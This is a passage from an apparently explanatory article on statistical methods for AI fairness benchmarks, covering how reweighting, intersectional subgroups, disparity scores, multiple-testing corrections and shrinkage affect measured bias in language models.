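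For questions that supply the evidence, BBQ's bias score is based only on answers other than "unknown". If researchers pool all these questions before applying the formula, each axis gets a weight proportional to its number of such answers, so the weights can differ between models that take the same test. Suppose a model gives such answers to 90 of 100 race questions, with a bias score of 0.1, and to 10 of 100 religion questions, with a score of 0.5. The pooled score is (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5)/100, or 0.14, while the simple average of the two axes is 0.3.

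Questions without evidence don't have this problem. Their formula also multiplies by the share of wrong answers, which makes the pooled score once again an average weighted by number of questions.

Opposite biases can also cancel when scores can fall on either side of neutral. If a model preferred stereotypes 60% of the time for race terms and about 41% of the time for all other terms, its official StereoSet score would be 50%, the same as an ideal model's. No choice of weights reliably prevents this. Averaging each axis's distance from 50% prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of the bias.

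### Choosing other weights

*Reweighting* makes some prompts count for more and others for less when researchers average the results. If group k has a share pₖ of the prompts and should have a share vₖ of the weight, each of its prompts gets the weight

wₖ = vₖ / pₖ

and the overall score becomes

S = Σₖ vₖ ȳₖ

Three choices of vₖ are common. Equal weights set it to 1/K for K groups, population weights to the group's share of a population, and user weights to the group's share of a product's users. The arguments for each are much the same as those for the reference distributions discussed earlier, except that weights don't require writing or discarding prompts.

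The next table applies them to the invented religion benchmark from the first section, where 10% of completions were negative for Christians, 20% for Muslims, 12% for Jews and 30% for Hindus. The population and user shares are also invented. The user shares might be those of a product sold mainly in India.

| Weights | Christian | Muslim | Jewish | Hindu | Overall score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
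| Prompt shares | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 14.3% | 1,000 |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 18.0% | 500 |
| Population | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 12.1% | 725 |
| Users | 5% | 20% | 5% | 70% | 26.1% | 100 |

The same completions give an overall rate from 12% to 26%. None of these figures is wrong, but if a company's users mostly ask about their religion, reporting 14.3% would badly understate how often they see hostile text about it.

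### The loss of precision

The last column of the table shows what reweighting costs. If scores vary by about the same amount in every group and the prompts are independent, the effective sample size is

n(eff) = n / Σₖ (vₖ² / pₖ)

The effective sample size equals n when the weights match the prompt shares and is smaller otherwise. With the user weights, 70% of the score depends on 50 prompts about Hindus, so the 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of only about 100.

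For equal axis weights on StereoSet's reported shares, the calculation is

n(eff)/n = 16 / (1/0.463 + 1/0.380 + 1/0.119 + 1/0.038) = 0.40

After reweighting, the 16,995 items give about as much precision as 6,900 equally weighted items, and the standard error grows by 57%. Each religion prompt counts about 12 times as much as a race prompt, and the religion prompts contribute two thirds of the variance. If religion has 7% of the items, as Nadeem and colleagues' counts imply, the loss of precision is smaller, and the effective sample size is about 57% of the total.

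For StereoSet, reweighting is worth the extra uncertainty because it raises model A's score from 5.7 to 9.75, a change much larger than that uncertainty. On a benchmark with a few hundred prompts, the reweighted score might be too noisy to use.

Researchers could also balance a benchmark by discarding prompts from the larger groups. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, call this the easiest way to match a sample to a target population, but point out that it reduces the amount of data. The loss is much larger than with reweighting. Cutting every StereoSet axis to the size of religion would leave 15% of the prompts. In BOLD, cutting every racial group to the size of the smallest would leave 412 of the 7,657 race prompts, while keeping all the prompts and weighting the groups equally gives an effective sample size of about 1,380. Discarding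 prompts also makes comparisons between the larger groups less precise. If European and African Americans in BOLD both had a rate of 20%, the gap between them would have a standard error of 5.6 points instead of 1.1.

Reweighting is an old technique in survey research. Shah and colleagues describe studies that use census data on race and gender to correct estimates of public health or election results based on social media. In those cases, researchers want to estimate something about a whole population, such as how many people will vote for a candidate, from a sample with the wrong mix of people. An overall fairness score is a similar kind of quantity, so the method applies to it too.

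Reweighting can't represent a group that has no prompts, because there is no result to multiply. If a group has very few prompts, reweighting gives a large weight to an unreliable average. With equal weights for BOLD's seven religions, a different result on one completion from the 12 Hinduism prompts would change the Hindu average by 8.3 points and the overall religion score by 1.2. If all the prompts about a group concern one stereotype, a larger weight makes that stereotype count for more, but the model's behaviour on other subjects stays untested.

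### Gaps between groups stay the same

Proposals for reweighting often overlook a simple limit. If every prompt about a group gets the same weight, the group's average doesn't change. Calling that weight c,

Σᵢ c yₖᵢ / Σᵢ c = ȳₖ

because c appears in every term above and below the line and cancels. When the group averages stay the same, so do the gaps between them. In all four rows of the table above, the model's rate of negative text is 20 points higher for Hindus than for Christians.

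Reweighting doesn't change the standard error of the gap either, because a larger weight for BOLD's Hispanic prompts doesn't make the estimate from them more precise.

Reweighting groups to match the population would not change a comparison between two named groups. Zhang and colleagues miss this in parts of their survey. They write that HolisticBias's racial skew may undermine evaluations unless researchers correct it by sampling or reweighting, "especially when conducting group-level comparisons". Their advice on StereoSet doesn't have this problem because it concerns an overall score.

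*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) uses a sample of 19,998 registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The sample had 5,000 White, 5,000 Black and 5,000 Hispanic voters, along with smaller numbers from other groups. The researchers weighted it to match the full voter file, which is 69.2% White and 21.5% Black, so each White voter got a weight of about 2.8 and each Black voter about 0.9.

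| | Original sample | Reweighted to the voter file |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of voters | 25% | 21.5% |
| White–Black gap in Democratic registration | −52.9 points | −52.9 points |
| White–Black gap in average age | 4.29 years | 4.29 years |

Reweighting can change an overall total without changing the difference between groups. In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters are registered Democrats. Reweighting lowers the Democratic share of these two groups combined from about 47% to about 33%, but leaves the 52.9-point difference between them unchanged.

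### When reweighting does change a gap

The result holds only if the weights are constant within each group being compared. Pipal and colleagues also tested software and language models that guess voters' race from their names, and here reweighting did change the estimated gaps. With labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated gap in Democratic registration rose from 33.8 points to 39.5, still well short of the true 52.9. The voters Haiku labels White include some who are Black and have a different weight from the rest, so reweighting changed the mix of people within each guessed group.

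Guessed labels, such as Zhang and colleagues' name-based race labels for RealToxicityPrompts, cause a related problem in fairness benchmarks. If they gave one weight to everyone they classified as Black and another to everyone they classified as White, the gap between those categories would stay the same, including any error from wrong guesses.

Reweighting by group also can't correct for selection within a group. Haiku gave no label for about half of the voters, and the Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were older than average (55.0 years against 50.1). Its labels overstated the White–Black age gap by 6.0 years, mainly because of whom it left out. Weighting by race can't correct for the missing older voters, and in this case it increased the error to 7.4 years. A similar problem arises when a model refuses certain prompts about one group, and correcting it requires standardising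 by prompt type.

Merged categories are another exception. In the invented religion benchmark, the average for all non-Christians is 18.6% with prompt weights, 20.7% with equal weights and 26.9% with the user weights. The gap between them and Christians therefore ranges from 8.6 to 16.9 points. Within each religion, all prompts have the same weight, but "non-Christian" combines three religions with different weights and different rates.

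### Comparing a group with the average

Some reports compare each group with the overall average instead of with another group. This comparison depends on the weights because the overall average does.

| Weights | Hindu minus Christian | Muslim minus overall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shares | 20 points | +5.7 points |
| Equal | 20 points | +2.0 points |
| Population | 20 points | +7.9 points |
| Users | 20 points | −6.1 points |

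The model writes negative text about Muslims more often than average under the first three sets of weights, but less often than average under the user weights. This is because the user weights count Hindus most heavily, and the model writes negative text about Hindus most often.

There is also a built-in advantage for large groups. The overall average includes the group itself, so

ȳₖ − S = (1 − vₖ)(ȳₖ − ȳ₋ₖ)

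where ȳ₋ₖ is the average for everyone else, using the same relative weights. A group with half of the weight shows only half of its true difference from the rest, and a group with 5% shows 95% of it. In the invented benchmark, Christians are 4.3 points below the overall average with prompt weights but 8.6 points below everyone else. A fixed threshold, such as flagging any group more than 5 points from the average, would miss them for this reason alone.

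Comparing each group with everyone else removes the advantage, but the result still depends on how the other groups are weighted. Comparing named groups in pairs avoids the problem.

### Reweighting training data

"Reweighting" also refers to a method for training models. Reweighting the training data changes what a model learns, so it can change how the model treats a group and the gap between groups. Findings about this method don't transfer to benchmark reweighting, which changes how researchers average a finished model's results.

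Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common version for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. For a person in group g with outcome c, the weight is

w(g, c) = P(g) P(c) / P(g, c)

The top of the fraction is how common that combination would be if the outcome were unrelated to the group, and the bottom is how common it is in the data. Take a minority group that makes up 20% of patients and has a disease rate of 13.5%, while the rate for everyone else is 10%. The overall rate is 10.7%, which gives these weights:

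| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| Majority group | 1.07 | 0.99 |

The training weights differ within each group, unlike the benchmark weights above. Sick patients from the minority group get less weight, so the model learns to predict the disease less often for that group.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each combination of group size and disease rate. In the case above, a standard statistical model missed 30.7% of sick patients in the minority group before reweighting and 36.8% after it, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Across the six kinds of model they tested, the share missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

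The method still looked successful by a common measure of fairness, the gap between the two groups' miss rates, which shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. But about three quarters of that improvement came from missing more sick people in the minority group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who looked only at an overall score would not have noticed the harm.

Reweighting harms small groups more because it pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's. When the group with more disease was the 80% majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points. In a minority with less disease than the majority, the miss rate fell by 11.2 points.

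These simulations assume that the records are accurate. Ionescu and colleagues give postpartum depression as an example where records may be inaccurate, because doctors screen women from racial and ethnic minorities less often. If the records miss many cases in a group, the group's recorded rate can be too low, and reweighting may correct some of the error. The study also used small prediction models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model. Still, its results are a good reason to check each group's error rates before and after any such correction.

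### What developers and test suites report

AI companies don't all report the same bias test. Anthropic gives BBQ its own section in recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists a single bias test, First-Person Fairness, which measures whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's name. Readers therefore can't use these documents to compare the two companies' models on the same bias test, even by reweighting the scores.

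Public test suites tend to score BBQ by accuracy. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the percentage of Parrish and colleagues' questions that a model answers correctly. Questions on sexual orientation carry only 1.5% of the weight in this average, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 98.5% if it answered everything else correctly. If BBQ's 11 categories had equal weight, the same model would score 90.9%. Accuracy also counts stereotyped answers the same as other mistakes, so it doesn't show whether a model's errors tend to follow stereotypes or go against them.

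Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses a set of 999 questions from Parrish and colleagues' benchmark. A random draw of that size would include about 15 questions on sexual orientation and 20 on religion, too few for a useful result on either. Stanford's AIMS lab classes the test as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them well. A failure in a small category is easiest to miss when the overall score is high. However, the individual answers are public, so anyone can calculate results by category or apply other weights.

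Sampling the categories equally can avoid most of these problems. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) used about 180 questions from each of BBQ's 11 categories to test whether compressing a model, by storing its numbers with 4 bits instead of 16, changes its results. With this design, the ordinary average already weights the categories equally, so it doesn't lose precision to reweighting. Reweighting a random sample from BBQ to give the same average would cut its effective sample size to a little under half.

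The study also reports a confidence interval for each category, and these show differences that an average would hide. Compression lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 8.9 points on age questions, with an interval from 4.4 to 13.9, and by 1.6 points on gender identity questions, with an interval that included zero. The study rightly treats these results as exploratory, since 11 categories and three models make 33 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance even if compression had no effect.

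*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which introduces a version of BBQ about stereotypes in the Philippines, calculates separate scores for each of its 123 templates and calls the result a "bias profile". The profile can show which stereotypes a model applies, but some scores are based on as few as 8 prompts. If a model named someone in all 8 and followed the stereotype half the time, the 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 200 prompts, the most that any template has, it would run from about −0.14 to 0.14.

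## Intersectional subgroups and disparity scores

Some biases, such as the "angry black woman" stereotype, concern people who belong to two groups at once. Finding them requires results for intersectional subgroups, which often have few prompts each. Five races, three genders and six religions make 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 subgroups, so a benchmark with 2,000 prompts has about 22 for each, even if it covers them evenly. At a 20% rate of negative text, the gap between two such subgroups has a standard error of 12 points, and a test has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 34 points.

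Benchmarks rarely cover groups evenly, and combining small groups produces much smaller subgroups. If one race has 5% of the prompts, one gender 10% and one religion 5%, and the three are unrelated, their combination has 0.025% of the prompts, or half a prompt out of 2,000. Adding more attributes makes the shortage worse. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before adding age. A benchmark with 22 prompts for each subgroup would need about 57,000 prompts.

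### Gaps hidden at an intersection

Researchers can't avoid the problem by checking one axis at a time. In this invented example, each of the four subgroups has the same number of prompts, and the table shows the share of negative completions.

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model can have no race gap or gender gap and still write negative text about Black women three times as often as about Black men or white women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which a program accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else, so it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. They call this "fairness gerrymandering" and found similar but less extreme cases when they applied standard machine-learning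 methods to real data.

Subgroup differences rarely cancel out exactly, but averaging often dilutes them. Suppose a model writes negative text about Black women 40% of the time and about everyone else 20% of the time. With four equally sized subgroups, the race gap and the gender gap are both 10 points, so the results look like two moderate biases instead of one large bias against Black women. Skewed coverage dilutes the race gap further. If only 50 of 1,000 prompts about Black people concern women, the average rate for Black people is 21% and the race gap is one point.

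Single-axis results poorly predict the size of a gap at an intersection. Microsoft's program in *Gender Shades* made no errors on lighter-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin type simply added up, its error rate for darker-skinned women would be 7.7%, the sum of its rates for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. The actual rate was 20.8%. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to argue for testing intersections directly.

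Averages can also hide gaps between subgroups in language models' decisions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports the net bias in six models' decisions for 15 combinations of gender and race, counting Muslim as a race. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, net bias was −4.0 points for white men, −5.9 for white women and +10.2 for white non-binary people. The simple average of these is 0.1, so a breakdown by race alone would suggest almost no net bias for white people.

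### Benchmarks that cover intersections

*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) tested early text generators on combinations of gender, disability and religion and concluded that results for single categories don't easily predict results for combinations. Since then, much of the work on intersections has used BBQ, because nearly half of its questions combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status.

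BBQ's coverage of intersections is thinner than that share suggests. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, kept only the questions whose two people differ on both attributes, such as a Black man and a white woman. That left 5,232 of the 15,960 questions on race and gender. For race and socioeconomic status, they also dropped questions that mention no occupation, and kept 2,880 of 11,160. However, comparing a Black man with a white woman mixes the effects of race, gender and their combination. Separating these effects also requires the discarded comparisons between people of the same gender or the same race.

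On the race and gender questions without evidence, five of the six models correctly answered "unknown" at least 99% of the time, while Llama 3 8B did so only 24% of the time. At 99% accuracy, 2,616 questions produce only about 26 answers that name anyone, to be divided among 30 combinations of race label and gender. Boufaied and colleagues rightly conclude that subgroup scores are not very informative here.

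When the text supplied the evidence, all six models answered questions combining race and socioeconomic status more accurately if the right answer fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o, for example, got 79% of those questions right, compared with 67% when the right answer went against a stereotype. For questions combining race and gender, the paper reports the reverse for five models, but those figures look wrong. Each model's accuracy on counter-stereotypical questions matches its bias score to two decimal places, although the two measure different things. One model also has a bias score of 0.99 with 92% accuracy, which is possible only if nearly every correct answer follows the stereotype, whereas BBQ is designed to balance the two kinds of answer. The reversal needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

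Other studies that used these BBQ questions are inconclusive. According to Boufaied and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found no clear overall pattern for race and gender and only a small effect for race and socioeconomic status. Context may partly explain this. Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, built a Japanese question-answering benchmark for intersectional bias and tested GPT-4o and Swallow, a model adapted to Japanese. The amount of bias for the same combination of attributes varied with the situation in the question, so a subgroup average from a few templates may reflect those templates more than the subgroup.

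In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden intersectional bias by editing existing texts, including film reviews and legal documents. Their software changes a word for one demographic attribute, then a word for another, then both, and discards edits that change the grammar. It counts a bias if the model's classification changes. GPT-3.5 rated one film review as negative. The rating stayed negative when only "people" became "trans women" or only "British" became "Pakistani", but turned positive when both changed.

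Across 18 models, 14.61% of the double edits changed the result. In 16.62% of those cases, neither single edit had done so, so about 2.4% of all double edits produced a change that single-axis tests would miss. The true share of hidden bias may be lower, because two edits can tip a borderline classification whatever the words mean, and the basic comparison has no control with two neutral edits. Some edits also change more than the people in the text. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes a reviewer's description of *The Aristocats* from "funny and cute" to "funny and manly".

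### Why disparity scores come out too high

With dozens of subgroups, researchers often condense the results into a disparity score, such as the highest average minus the lowest. This score is too high on average, even when each subgroup's average is an unbiased estimate. The highest average tends to be one that chance variation in the completions pushed up, and the lowest tends to be one that it pushed down, so both errors widen the gap. A gap between two groups that researchers choose in advance doesn't have this problem.

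Suppose ten groups each have a true rate of 20% and 50 prompts. Each group's measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The highest of ten draws from the same normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard errors on average, so the expected disparity score is about 17 points, although the true disparity is zero.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the 2,000-prompt benchmark, with even coverage and a model that treats everyone identically.

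| Breakdown | Subgroups | Prompts in each | Expected highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 667 | 2.6 points |
| Race | 5 | 400 | 4.7 points |
| Religion | 6 | 333 | 5.6 points |
| Race and gender | 15 | 133 | 12 points |
| All three | 90 | 22 | about 40 points |

Taken at face value, these scores would suggest that the model is slightly biased on each axis and severely biased at the intersections. The same caution applies to the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, which range from −11.0 for Hispanic women to +10.2 for white non-binary people. Fifteen subgroups with no true differences in score would produce a range that wide, on average, if each figure had a standard error of about 6 points.

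In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six disparity scores, most of them from research papers or fairness software. The scores include the highest group value minus the lowest, the ratio of the highest to the lowest, the largest distance from the average and the variance. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, all six scores were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

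### Correcting the variance

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the error. Let ȳ be the simple average of the K group averages ȳₖ. The variance between groups is

V = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (ȳₖ − ȳ)²

Let σₖ be the standard error of group k's average, and assume that the groups' prompts are independent. The proof has four steps:

1. Expanding the squares gives Σₖ (ȳₖ − ȳ)² = Σₖ ȳₖ² − Kȳ².
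2. The expected value of ȳₖ² is μₖ² + σₖ², because the expected square of any estimate is its true value squared plus its variance.
3. The variance of ȳ is (1/K²) Σₖ σₖ², so the expected value of Kȳ² is Kμ̄² + (1/K) Σₖ σₖ², where μ̄ is the average of the true rates.
4. Subtracting the third result from the second and dividing by K − 1 gives

E[V] = V(true) + (1/K) Σₖ σₖ²

On average, the measured variance is therefore too high by the average squared standard error. The correction subtracts an estimate of that amount:

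V(corrected) = V − (1/K) Σₖ σ̂ₖ²

For the ten identical groups, the expected value of V is 32 squared points. All of this is noise, and the correction brings it to about zero. In the invented religion benchmark, the measured variance between the four religions is 82.7, which is a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The average squared standard error is 14.0, so the corrected variance is 68.6 and the corrected standard deviation is 8.3 points. Three quarters of the correction comes from the 50 prompts about Hindus.

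The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies still use it. By convention, they replace a negative result with zero because a variance cannot be negative. As a result, the corrected score is still slightly too high on average when the true differences are small.

A confidence interval for the corrected variance needs a second correction. A common way to get an interval is the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. But the observed average of a group already differs from its true rate by chance, and each new sample then differs from the observed average by chance as well. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a resampled average around the true rate is

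2μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ − μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ²

which is almost twice the usual μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ. Subtracting the usual amount from each bootstrap sample removes only about half of the noise, so they subtract the larger amount. They tested the method on 100 groups with 5,000 people in total. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance.

| True rates and group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
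|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In 1,000 trials with no true difference between the groups, the intervals without the second correction never included zero, so an auditor using them would have found a disparity every time.

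They also applied the method to real data, the 1994 US census records of 48,842 people. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on the rest. White people made up 86% of the test set and American Indians and Eskimos 0.9%, while the smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1%, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they did not show a clear disparity. However, the smallest groups had so few high earners that the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

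### A test that adapts to subgroup size

Ferrara and colleagues test each subgroup against everyone outside it, with a method that depends on the amount of data. They count positive and negative outcomes inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, they divide the gap by its standard error, using essentially the same formula as for any two groups, and report a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. If 20% of completions are negative, a subgroup needs about 150 prompts to produce 30 negative ones, so usually none of the 90 subgroups would qualify for this test.

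For smaller subgroups they use a Bayesian test:

1. Start with a flat prior, which treats every possible set of probabilities for the four outcomes as equally likely.
2. Update it with the four counts, so that probabilities closer to the data become more likely.
3. Draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculate the gap for each.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps, and report a disparity if it excludes zero.

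In the same census data, one subgroup consists of two girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "Other". The model predicted a low income for both. The large-sample formula gives an interval of −20.4 to −19.2 points for the gap, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval runs from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

If a subgroup is too small, no result can count as evidence of a disparity. When a program rejects 90% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage. When the rejection rate is 50%, a subgroup of 10 needs nine rejections. The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), calls the range where data are too sparse a "no-power zone".

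The same limit applies to language models when hostile text is rare. If a model produces hostile text for 10% of all prompts, the test can't detect better-than-average treatment of a subgroup with fewer than 35 prompts, even if none of the completions are hostile. At a rate of 2%, the minimum is 182 prompts. To detect worse treatment of a subgroup with 22 prompts when the general rate is 20%, the test requires at least nine negative completions, or 41%. If the subgroup's true rate were 40%, twice the average, the test would detect the disparity only about 55% of the time.

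The flat prior can cause false alarms in the smallest subgroups. Suppose 10% of a model's completions are negative in every subgroup, and one subgroup has a single prompt. If that completion is negative, the 95% interval for the subgroup's rate starts at 16%, above the true 10%, so the test flags a disparity. This false alarm happens 10% of the time, twice as often as a 5% test should allow. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors that use rates from training data, which would be safer here. Setting a minimum subgroup size would prevent the most extreme cases.

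### Testing many subgroups

Even a perfectly calibrated test produces false alarms when it is run many times. If a model treats everyone identically, testing each of 90 subgroups at a 5% significance level would produce 4.5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one would be 99% if the tests were independent. Comparing every pair of subgroups would take 4,005 tests and produce about 200 false alarms on average.

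Ferrara and colleagues adjust for the size of each subgroup but not for the number of subgroups. Their census analysis covers five races, four age bands and two sexes, singly and in every combination, so each version of the model undergoes up to 89 tests. If there were no disparities, about four of those tests would produce false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 90 tests, the level falls from 5% to 0.056%, and a gap has to reach 3.45 standard errors instead of 1.96. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%. Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the correction only for independent groups and leave overlapping ones, such as women and Black women, as an open problem. The 5% limit also holds for overlapping groups, because the chance that any of several events happens can't exceed the sum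 of their chances, but overlap makes the correction stricter than necessary.

The correction makes the shortage of prompts more serious. In a single test comparing a subgroup of 22 prompts with everyone else, researchers could detect a gap of about 24 points with 80% power. With the correction for 90 tests, the gap has to be about 37 points for the same power. A practical alternative is to use the first round to find the few subgroups with the largest gaps, then test only those subgroups with new prompts. The new prompts are essential because the original results for those subgroups are extreme partly by chance.

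Researchers also have to choose the subgroups before they see the results. Kearns and colleagues point out that if critics could define a group afterwards, they could accuse any imperfect program of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

### Weighting by subgroup size

Kearns and colleagues deal with small subgroups by multiplying each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population. A model passes if, for every subgroup G,

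P(G) × |rate for G − overall rate| ≤ γ

where P(G) is the subgroup's share and γ is the largest value the auditor will accept. This makes estimation much easier, because the weight shrinks the noise in a small subgroup's result along with the disparity. The data needed to check every combination of yes-or-no attributes then grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of combinations doubles with each one.

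But this rule protects small groups much less. With γ at 1 percentage point, a group with 20% of the prompts can differ from the average by at most 5 points. One of the 90 subgroups, with 1.1% of the prompts, can differ by up to 90 points. If a model's overall rate of negative text were 20%, it could write negative text about that subgroup every time and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues object that small groups often include people who already face discrimination, so the rule gives the least protection to some of those who need it most.

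In a benchmark, the weight also depends on coverage. Only 1.3% of BOLD's race prompts are about Hispanic Americans, so a 50-point disparity for them would count as about 0.7 points. If each of the four racial groups had a quarter of the prompts, the same disparity would count as 12.5 points. A company could therefore improve its score by testing a group less. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of a program that is 15% accurate for a minority and 85% accurate overall. The weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 if 1% of the data comes from the minority, and 0.14 if 20% does (the paper prints 0.014, apparently by mistake). In their experiments, adding data about small subgroups raised the weighted score consistently on two datasets and less regularly on two others.

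The weighting also explains why Boufaied and colleagues, using a version of this score, found values of 0.03 or less for every model, which they interpreted as low disparity. With 30 subgroups of equal size, the score can't exceed 0.033 even if one subgroup's rate is 100 points from the average, and a score of 0.02 would mean a difference of 60 points. They also used an unweighted score, the ratio between two subgroups' rates. It was often infinite because some subgroup had no favourable answers, so neither score is much use with so little data.

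Němeček and colleagues still use the weighted measure to search for the worst-treated subgroup, because sparse data distort it less than they distort ratios. They concede that neglecting small subgroups is a weakness, but see value in checking every subgroup that has enough data. The weighted score is also a reasonable measure of total harm, since a disparity that affects 1% of people changes fewer outcomes than the same disparity would if it affected 20%. It is a bad measure of how a model treats a particular group, so auditors who report it should also give the unweighted gap and its confidence interval.

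One alternative from Himmelreich and colleagues requires the developer to show that the model performs well enough for everyone. For negative text, an auditor would calculate an upper confidence limit for each subgroup's rate and report the highest one. If the true rate were 20% for all 90 subgroups, a benchmark with 22 prompts per subgroup could typically show only that every rate was below about 60%. With 400 prompts per subgroup, that limit would fall to just under 30%, so developers would have a reason to test small groups more. This approach needs no correction for the number of subgroups, because a model can pass wrongly only if the worst-treated subgroup's own limit is too low, but it does need an interval that works for small samples.

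## Estimating results for small subgroups

A subgroup with 22 prompts is too small to give a precise estimate on its own, but researchers can also use related data from the rest of the benchmark. For example, a benchmark with few prompts about Black women probably has many more about Black people and about women, and these can help predict the result for Black women. Statisticians call this *borrowing information*. The usual technique is *shrinkage*, which pulls each subgroup's measured result towards a prediction based on other data. The fewer prompts a subgroup has, the stronger the pull.

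### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a model's completions are negative overall, and the rate is 4 points higher for Black people and 2 points higher for women. If the two effects add up, the rate for Black women should be 26%. The benchmark has 25 prompts about Black women, and 10 of the completions, or 40%, are negative.

The shrunken estimate is a weighted average of the measured rate ȳ and the prediction m:

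estimate = γȳ + (1 − γ)m, where γ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the measured rate, and τ is the typical distance between a subgroup's true rate and its prediction. With the variance for a 20% rate, σ is √(0.16/25), or 8 points. Researchers estimate τ from the spread of all the subgroups' measured rates around their predictions, after subtracting sampling noise as in the variance correction for disparity scores. If τ is 6 points, γ is 36/(36 + 64), or 0.36, and the estimate is 0.36 × 40 + 0.64 × 26, or 31%.

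The next table keeps the measured rate at 40% and varies the number of prompts about Black women. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Prompts | Weight on own result (γ) | Shrunken estimate | Standard error, separate | Standard error, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 27.4% | 17.9 | 5.7 |
| 25 | 0.36 | 31.0% | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 38.6% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

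The last column, σ√γ, is valid if the predictions are right on average and this subgroup is no more unusual than the others. In that case, shrinkage makes 25 prompts as informative as about 69 would be without it. If the prompts come from only a few templates, σ has to be calculated from the effective sample size, or the formula will give a noisy result too much weight.

### Structured regression

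Herlihy and colleagues developed a method that estimates the effects of race, gender and their combinations in one step. It treats each subgroup's true result as a sum:

μₐ = θ₀ + θ(race) + θ(age) + θ(gender) + θ(subgroup) + θ(other features)

The baseline θ₀ applies to everyone, and the next three terms each apply to everyone of the same race, age band or gender. The subgroup term is an *interaction term*, a separate adjustment for one combination of race, age band and gender, such as Hispanic women over 80. The other features, such as how often patients had been in hospital before, might explain a difference without reference to identity.

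With a term for every subgroup, the model could reproduce the measured results exactly, noise included. A penalty on large terms prevents this. The method, a form of *lasso* regression, chooses the terms that minimise

Σₐ (1/σₐ²)(μ̂ₐ − ȳₐ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first sum measures how far the estimates μ̂ₐ are from the measured results, with less weight on noisy subgroups. The second adds up the sizes of all the terms except the baseline. If λ is zero, the method returns the separate estimates, and if λ is very large, it gives every subgroup the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and checking it against the remaining tenth.

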